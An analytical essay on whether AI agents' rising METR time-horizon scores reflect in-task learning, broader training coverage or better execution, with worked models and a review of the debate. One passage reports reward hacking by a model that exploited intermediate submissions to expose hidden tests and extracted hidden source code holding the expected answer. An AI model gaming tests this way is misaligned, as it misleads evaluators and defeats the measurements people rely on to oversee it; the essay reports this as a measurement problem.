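# Do long-horizon task benchmarks measure learning or recombination of pretrained knowledge?

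## What task-duration scores measure

Long-horizon task benchmarks consist of software and research tasks that take skilled people hours or days. AI systems' scores on these benchmarks have risen exponentially for several years. It is unclear whether the systems have become better at working out new things during a task, or whether training has taught them more of what the task requires before they start.

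The systems begin as large language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, and in doing so picks up many facts and techniques. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. Coding and mathematics suit this training because a program can check the answer. To turn the model into an agent, engineers add a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory files and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again.

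Training coverage is the share of the knowledge and techniques a task needs that the model already has from pretraining and later training. When coverage is high, a model can often solve a new task by recombination, which means combining what it learned in training, as an experienced programmer builds another web shop from familiar parts. In-task learning means gaining knowledge or skill during a task that the model lacked at the start, and then using it. An agent that works out the layout of an undocumented file format by experiment, and then writes a program to read it, has done some in-task learning. If it keeps the result for later tasks, in its weights or in stored notes, that is continual learning. The boundaries blur in practice, because reading an error message and fixing the bug is a minor form of in-task learning, and all learning draws on prior knowledge.

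Contamination is the extreme case of coverage, in which a model's training data contains benchmark tasks, solutions or close copies. Researchers who want low coverage test agents on a private codebase, source code that was never public and so is unlikely to have been in training data. Others use an unfamiliar domain, where the rules or content are rare or absent in training data.

### How METR computes a time horizon

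The best-known long-horizon scores come from METR, a research nonprofit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve gives an AI agent an even chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, though readers often mistake it for how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

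The tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a broader set covering software, machine learning and cybersecurity; and a group of much shorter exercises. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR acknowledges that this makes them much cleaner than most paid work, which often has vague goals and involves other people.

To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's human baseline time. (A geometric mean averages logarithms, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.) According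 to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley, METR used an expert's figure instead for 29% of the tasks in its suite until late 2026, because too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable for some other reason.

To test the agent, METR staff first try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times independently on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. Afterwards they look for reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the intended task. Automated searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide what to do with them.

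What remains is a table of successes and failures against human time, and METR fits a logistic curve to it. If *t* is the human baseline time of a task and *p* the agent's chance of success, the curve in Nguyen and Fithian's notation is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is the agent's capability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon *t* satisfies log₂ *t* = α/β.

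Take an invented agent and five invented tasks, with six runs on each:

| Human baseline time | Successes in six runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 87% |
| 128 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 1 | 13% |
| 2,048 minutes | 0 | 2% |

The best fit has α ≈ 6.78 and β ≈ 0.97. The ratio α/β is about 7, and 2⁷ is 128, so this agent has a 50% time horizon of about 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes for real agents, is about 47 minutes.

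A real agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR examined the agent's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and succeeded on only some attempts at the rest. Something other than length must therefore affect its success. Training coverage may explain the differences, but confusing instructions or overly strict scoring would produce the same pattern.

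### Learning time inside the human baseline

The people METR times are experts in their field but new to the task. They haven't worked with the code or tried the task before, and they have no colleague to ask. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and says its figures likely overstate the time needed by someone who already knows the project. The measured time includes both learning enough to start and doing the work, and METR does not record the two separately.

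An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether it learned what it needed during a task or already knew it from training. Suppose a task takes contractors four hours, three of them spent understanding an obscure software library and one spent writing code. For an agent whose training covered the library, this is in effect a one-hour task. Another agent, whose training included nothing about the library, might arrive at the same working code by reading the source and experimenting. Both results count as successes on a four-hour task, and the curves fitted to the two agents' results would look the same.

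There are hints in both directions about which kind of agent is more common. METR explains the speed of its agents largely by their taking fewer actions than people, since they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things, which sounds like coverage. But METR also chooses tasks that do not split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its model of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent has to carry information forward from one step to the next to complete such a task. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rise in horizons mainly to greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. They did not list stored knowledge, and adapting to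 mistakes is at least related to in-task learning. METR computes the horizon from final outcomes alone, so it is compatible with any mixture of coverage and in-task learning.

### The trend since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated that frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. They found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have grown faster since 2024. They calculated that if the results carried over to real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

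In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task suite, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and revising 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured the models that were still available and close to the frontier.

| Model | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 (confidence interval) |
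|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. Counting only models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024, from 109 days to 89. METR says this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore noticeably change the measured rate of progress for the same models.

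The next models soon reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described a January prediction that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that forecast much too conservative, but also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

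METR responded with new measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, and a few that require judgment and that no program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

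In a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by a little over three, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten. The new rate differs little from the recent trend, however, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the figures that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and since 2024. Some press accounts confuse the older rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, which is close to the pace since 2023, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

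### Where the measurement is weak

Few of the tasks are long, and most of the human times for the long ones are estimates. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human baseline times for five and used estimates for the other 26. Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates. Long tasks are hard to time because each attempt at a week-long task takes up a week of an expert's time, and some attempts fail.

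Because there is so little data at the top, small decisions in the analysis change the results. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that stops fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and barely changed those of older models. In June METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tasks. It called the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and some further evidence from Anthropic supported this reading. This approach is reasonable, but for the most capable models it partly uses the trend in place of the measurements that should test it.

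Gains at the lower end of the scale are also hard to compare with gains higher up. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without that assumption, letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. It was nearly linear over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was scarcely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in this flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, which is not an artifact of the fitting procedure because that procedure does not use release dates.

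Reward hacking does the most damage to individual estimates. When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose information about a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

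| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

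The invented agent from earlier shows why the spread can be so wide. It failed eleven of its twelve runs on the two longest tasks. Suppose that in four of those failures, two on each task, it had reached the right output by an exploit. Counting those four of its thirty runs as successes more than triples the 50% horizon, from 128 minutes to about 416 (nearly seven hours). The 80% horizon falls from 47 minutes to 45, even though the results on the short tasks haven't changed. The curve has only two parameters, so more success on long tasks flattens it and lowers the success rate it predicts on short ones. METR (2026) lists this among the known limitations of the method and cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate.

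METR treats each human baseline time as exactly known, though it may rest on two or three successful attempts or on somebody's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final figures. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which makes sense because METR's average leaves out people who gave up, and most of them would have needed longer than those who finished.

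Doubling times are steadier than the horizons themselves because the trend is measured on a logarithmic scale. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. It would change only if the factor varied with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger contractors on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. Those contractors' times would then be too short by the standard of the people who did the easy tasks, so recent horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. If experts overestimated how long week-long tasks take, the bias would run the other way.

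## Why one rising score fits several explanations

Any of three changes could have produced the growth in time horizons. Training may have left fewer gaps in what AI models know, models may have become better at filling gaps during a task, or they may make fewer mistakes when carrying out steps they already understand. The last change, better execution, requires neither wider knowledge nor any learning. A simple formula for how agents fail on long tasks shows why the time horizon alone cannot distinguish between the three.

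### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% time horizon *H* is the agent's half-life. On a task of human length *T*, the chance of success is

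*P* = 2^(−*T*/*H*)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any subtask meant failing the whole task. This structure also explains why an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has only a one-in-four chance of finishing two days' work in a row.

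Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had measured 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The formula also explains why the two horizons double at the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. Their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, it would have fallen to about 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord miscalculates this as 6.25%), but it was above 20%.

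In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with length:

*P* = 2^(−(*T*/*H*)^*k*)

At *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and below 1 the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 84% of tasks a tenth as long, compared with 25% and 93% under the half-life model. Newer AI models had lower failure rates at every task length, but their *k* hardly differed from that of older ones.

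A declining failure rate could mean that agents learn during a task, but it can also appear without any learning. METR's data compare separate tasks of different lengths and do not track the failure rate within a single run. If some tasks are easier than others per minute of human time, perhaps because they use familiar tools, the successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easier ones. The overall failure rate will then fall with task length even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord pointed out this effect in 2025.

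### Two agents with the same horizon

The half-life model doesn't explain why an agent fails. The following extension, invented for illustration and not taken from Ord or METR, adds some causes. Suppose a task needs one piece of knowledge for every τ minutes of human time, so a task of length *T* needs *T*/τ pieces. Each piece is missing from the agent's training with probability *m*. The agent acquires a missing piece during the task with probability *q*, and with probability *e* it makes an error in the corresponding step and never repairs it.

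The agent lacks a given piece when it is missing and the agent fails to acquire it, which has probability *m*(1 − *q*). Its chance of getting through one piece is therefore

*s* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*(1 − *q*))

The whole task succeeds with probability *s*^(*T*/τ). Setting this to one half gives the horizon:

*H* = τ ln 2 / (−ln *s*)

Now let τ be 30 minutes and *e* be zero. Agent A has broad training and learns nothing during tasks. Agent B has four times as many gaps as agent A but fills three-quarters of them as it works. The last two rows show two ways to improve agent B.

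| Agent | *m* | *q* | Horizon in a familiar domain | Horizon where training covered nothing (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.043 | 0 | 7.9 hours | none: fails every task |
| B | 0.172 | 0.75 | 7.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| B with half the gaps | 0.086 | 0.75 | 15.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| B with half the learning failures | 0.172 | 0.875 | 15.9 hours | 2.6 hours |

A and B get the same score on a benchmark of familiar tasks, as does a third agent with no gaps and an error rate *e* of 0.043. Both improvements to B double its horizon on familiar tasks, but only better learning helps it where training covered nothing. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, tentatively suggests that horizons depend mostly on data. The trend would then come from a falling *m*. That may be right, but a rising *q* or a falling *e* would produce the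 same trend.

One of the illustration's strong assumptions is that pieces are independent. Real gaps probably come in clusters, because a model that has never seen a library will lack many facts about it at once. In the recorded talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec describes some clustering in METR's results, where groups of tasks have results that move together in ways METR's curve doesn't explain. A more flexible formula removed a similar pattern among the AI models but not the one among the tasks. If gaps cluster, they are concentrated in fewer tasks and more of the long tasks have none, so success falls more slowly with length than the illustration's formula predicts.

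The half-life model also treats the pieces of a task as equally hard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* assumes instead that a long task is about as hard as its hardest subtask, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. (Bradley–Terry scores work like chess ratings, with the odds of success equal to the ratio of the agent's score to the task's.) An agent would then succeed on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon. This account fits the data about as well as the half-life model, but under it a longer horizon means that an agent can do harder things, not that it can do more things in a row without failing.

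The most doubtful assumption is that *q* stays the same in a new domain. Software gives quick feedback through error messages and tests, so an agent that fills three-quarters of its gaps there may fill far fewer where feedback is slow or vague. Part of *q* must also come from training, because an agent has to know how to run a useful experiment before it can learn from one. B's 1.2 hours is therefore closer to a best-case estimate than a forecast.

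### Errors in carrying out a known plan

Better execution alone can account for a large rise in horizons. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error, it has an even chance of completing ln 2 / (−ln *p*) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore makes the horizon ten times longer.

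*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this relation and then uses a task that measures execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, so the prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones had the same dictionary.

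Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which their developers had trained with reinforcement learning, did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

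Reasoning also allowed models to do much more in a single turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up to 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude-4 Sonnet up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176. Memorized answers cannot explain these differences, because a program generates each problem from scratch.

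This is good evidence that execution can improve a great deal on its own, but weaker evidence that better execution explains METR's trend. An agent with tools would write a few lines of code to add the numbers. The scoring also treats any error as final, while a software agent can run its tests and try again. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

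Agents doing more realistic work also make errors in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Across both settings, the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed runs. An agent that noticed its first error, worked out the cause and fixed it would avoid many of these failures and have a lower *e*. But working out the cause is a small piece of in-task learning, so the two explanations overlap here.

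It is less clear whether bunched errors make long tasks harder than the half-life model predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, argues that they do. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell less than independent errors would predict. It went from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation gives 34%, and fell no further on the longest tasks. Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of that gap, though probably not all of it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests instead that runs either go well or derail badly, for reasons researchers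 cannot yet predict.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where agents fail in long runs. Their benchmark, HORIZON, starts with short tasks that an agent can solve and lengthens them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The tasks cover web browsing, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, neither of which was a frontier model by the time of the study, and 36.3% of the 3,132 runs succeeded. Success rates usually held up for the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. On the robot-arm tasks, they dropped sharply at the first extension. GPT-5-mini fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer, and Claude-4-Sonnet fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

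In one web task, an agent had to, among other things, add a detergent to a wish list and find the total of the latest cancelled order. It added a detergent, opened the order history and found the total. It then decided it still needed to add a detergent and searched the shop again. It had shown it could do each part, but it failed because it lost track of what it had done.

Agents had solved the short versions, so missing knowledge of the parts is unlikely to have caused most of these failures. Most were not execution failures in the narrow sense of Sinha and colleagues either. An AI judge, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 runs, attributed 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's to planning, such as skipping a necessary step or doing things in the wrong order. It attributed only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks to an accumulation of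 earlier errors, and none elsewhere. The split between the two models needs some caution, because the paper's text and its chart captions disagree about which versions these were. Training can also cover how to plan a long task. A model might know every part of a task but have seen few examples of such parts combined into a long one, in which case more training on long tasks would raise its score.

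### When a tenfold gain is a small one

All three explanations are attempts to account for a pace of progress, so it matters whether equal multiples of the horizon are equal amounts of progress. The invented formula assumes that difficulty grows in step with human time. Nguyen and Fithian, who let METR's results determine the relationship, replaced log₂ *t* in METR's equation with a curve *f*, the same for every AI system, which can bend but never fall:

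log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

They fitted the curve to four-fifths of the task families and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every family had been used for testing. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, perhaps because people spend the extra minutes on things that are very easy for a model, such as typing and looking up commands, though Nguyen and Fithian do not test this. Whatever the reason, a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a smaller improvement than the tenfold figure suggests. The regularity of the doublings comes partly from the scale, so each doubling need not reflect an equal increase in training data or in the ability to learn.

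The correction matters little for recent models because the curve and the straight line nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Once rescaled, the capability scores α also match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's chart seems to be a good record of overall ability on its tasks, even where its times in minutes are misleading. The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Beyond that, the curve could flatten or steepen, so going from a week to a month might be much easier or much harder than going from a day to a week.

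Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's repeated runs of a system on the same task agree more often than independent runs would, which is a clue about causes. In 83% of the sets, every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. On tasks at its 7.9-hour horizon, agent A either has every piece it needs or doesn't, so its six runs always agree. If agent B has a fresh chance to learn each missing piece in each run, its six runs agree on only about 15% of such tasks. If failures were purely random slips, six runs would agree on 3% of them.

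Missing knowledge, unclear instructions, or a faulty scorer would each explain the high agreement. Learning during the task could also produce it, if B could always work out some things and never others.

### What each explanation predicts

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change what training covers while keeping the work otherwise similar, or watch whether an agent improves during a run. The table lists the results to expect if only one explanation applied, though more than one surely applies to real agents. The change from older to newer models is often more informative than any one model's score, as the two improved versions of agent B show.

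| Evidence | Coverage | In-task learning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination checks | Scores drop on fresh tasks if models had seen the answers; little drop if they had learned only the techniques | Little drop on fresh tasks of the same kind | Little drop on fresh tasks with as many steps |
| Private code | A large drop where the code relies on in-house tools and conventions, a small one where it resembles public code | A smaller drop, with agents spending more effort on reading and experiments | Little drop if the agent has the knowledge it needs and the task is no longer |
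| Unfamiliar domains | Near-total failure, with little gain from one model generation to the next | Lower scores than in familiar domains, but clearly above zero and rising with each generation | Good scores if the instructions supply the rules and a plan, poor ones if the agent must discover them |
| Improvement within a run | Later attempts at similar problems go no better than the first | Later attempts go better, and the gain disappears if the agent loses its history and notes | No improvement with practice, and more errors after a first mistake |

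## The case that broader training explains the rise

On this view, AI models handle longer tasks mainly because developers have taught them more of what the tasks require. In the formula from the previous section, *m*, the share of the required knowledge that the agent lacks, has fallen, while *q*, the agent's chance of filling a gap during the task, has changed little. The argument starts from the difference between having a skill and being able to learn one.

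### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, but one needs a hundred games and the other needs a hundred million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

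Developers can make a program more skilful without making it learn more efficiently, by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet argued that with no limit on either, they can give a program any level of skill. This is easy to overlook because skill does indicate intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it from the games that fit into one life. We can't make the same inference about a program whose developers can supply as many games as they like.

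A longer time horizon is good evidence that a model has become more skilled, but poor evidence that it learns more efficiently, because time horizons don't separate training coverage from in-task learning. For the same reason, a longer horizon doesn't show that efficiency hasn't improved, so anyone who attributes the rise to coverage needs separate evidence for that claim.

Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test on which skill would be harder to gain through more training data. Its puzzles assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Frontier models' scores on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, rose steeply during 2026, which is hard to explain if only the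 coverage of training data has improved.

Chollet also separates knowledge about the world from assumptions about how to learn, such as expecting events to have causes. A fair test should control for the knowledge, but he counts the assumptions as part of intelligence, while admitting that the line between the two is subjective. This allows a different reading of the trend, because by his reasoning a model that learned in training to investigate unfamiliar code has become more intelligent, even though the improvement came from data.

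### Why models do not improve on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has argued since mid-2025 that models can't learn new tasks on the job as employees do. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and that the biologist's next small task would need another round of training, whereas an employer can simply show a person what to look for.

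Agents can write notes for later sessions, but Patel doubts that notes are enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves written advice for the next, but no student will play well on the first attempt, no matter how long the line is.

The analogy is weaker for software than for music. Much of what a newcomer to a software project needs to know can be written down, such as which server runs the tests and which module nobody should touch. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, replied that Patel was describing a systems problem, not a learning problem, and that better managing the information a model sees would solve much of it. Others expected continual learning itself to arrive soon, including the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted a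 satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

METR's tasks would not reveal the deficit Patel describes. Each run starts from scratch, so forgetting what it learned in the previous run doesn't lower an agent's score. Time horizons could therefore keep growing while models remained bad at jobs that depend on remembering earlier work.

Patel's forecast has changed a great deal since December 2025, when Patel expected human-level AI in "the next decade or two". Some people thought automated AI researchers would solve the learning problem sooner, but Patel found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could do so. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) accepts roughly that scenario and expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research, like mathematics, offers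 many results that a computer can check and has needed little new theory to progress. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities. Patel said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Patel now thinks narrow systems can make the discoveries that produce general ones.

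### Frozen weights and new ideas

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it picks up during a task has to fit in its context window, the text it can process at one time. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that storing information in the context window cannot replace learning that changes the weights. Twenty years of work can turn a 15-year-old into a world expert, but no set of notes would do the same.

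As an experiment, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a model passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. According to Byrnes, a subject made of many ideas that depend on one another needs more successive steps than the stack allows. Eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. The model can write notes, but it must process them with the same unchanged weights. A person reading the same books for months changes as they read, so sentences that were once gibberish become clear.

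One reader replied that when a model writes down a conclusion from its top layers, its bottom layers can then read it, so the model can take more successive steps than a single pass allows. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can quickly use. This reader agreed that current models are bad at such learning and would fail the experiment, but thought that further scaling might fix that. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and that the model's own notes are just more text of the same kind, but acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. A milder version of Byrnes's claim has some support. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that learning from context is quick and needs few resources but usually cannot by itself match the gains from changing the weights.

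In the same discussion, Byrnes applied the argument to METR's tasks. Frontier models have been trained on at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century to read, day and night. Byrnes believes someone who had read that much could do METR's eight-hour tasks "without 'learning' anything new whatsoever", just by recombining what they already knew.

This is the purest form of the coverage explanation, but it depends partly on a narrow use of "learning". Byrnes reserves the word for acquiring new ways of thinking, so working out an undocumented file format by experiment wouldn't count, although it is in-task learning as defined here. If Byrnes is right, there is a limit to how deep in-task learning can go, but models may still have improved a great deal within that limit. Byrnes maintained the main claim throughout the comments on the post, but warned readers not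 to conclude from it that language models are stupid or could never scale to superintelligence.

### How training comes to resemble the tests

Since 2024, reinforcement learning has given developers a powerful way to increase coverage in software. A coding environment might contain a set of tests and a software project that is missing a feature. A thousand copies of the model try to add the feature, and training reinforces the attempts that pass the tests. METR's automatically scored tasks have much the same form. Training on thousands of such environments could raise a model's time horizon even if none of them copied a METR task.

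In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) says that training a model in each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, so developers first need people to show it how to do the task. Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit specialists to polish Word documents or draft securities filings. The December essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, except that experts now supply worked examples instead of rules. Millidge took the effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning.

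Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them on every skill in advance, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. But training a skill in advance can still make sense for models that learn on the job. A developer can teach a model to use a spreadsheet once and sell the result to everyone, while a model that had to learn this during a task would waste time and money doing so in every session. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but not for the company-specific knowledge that most jobs require.

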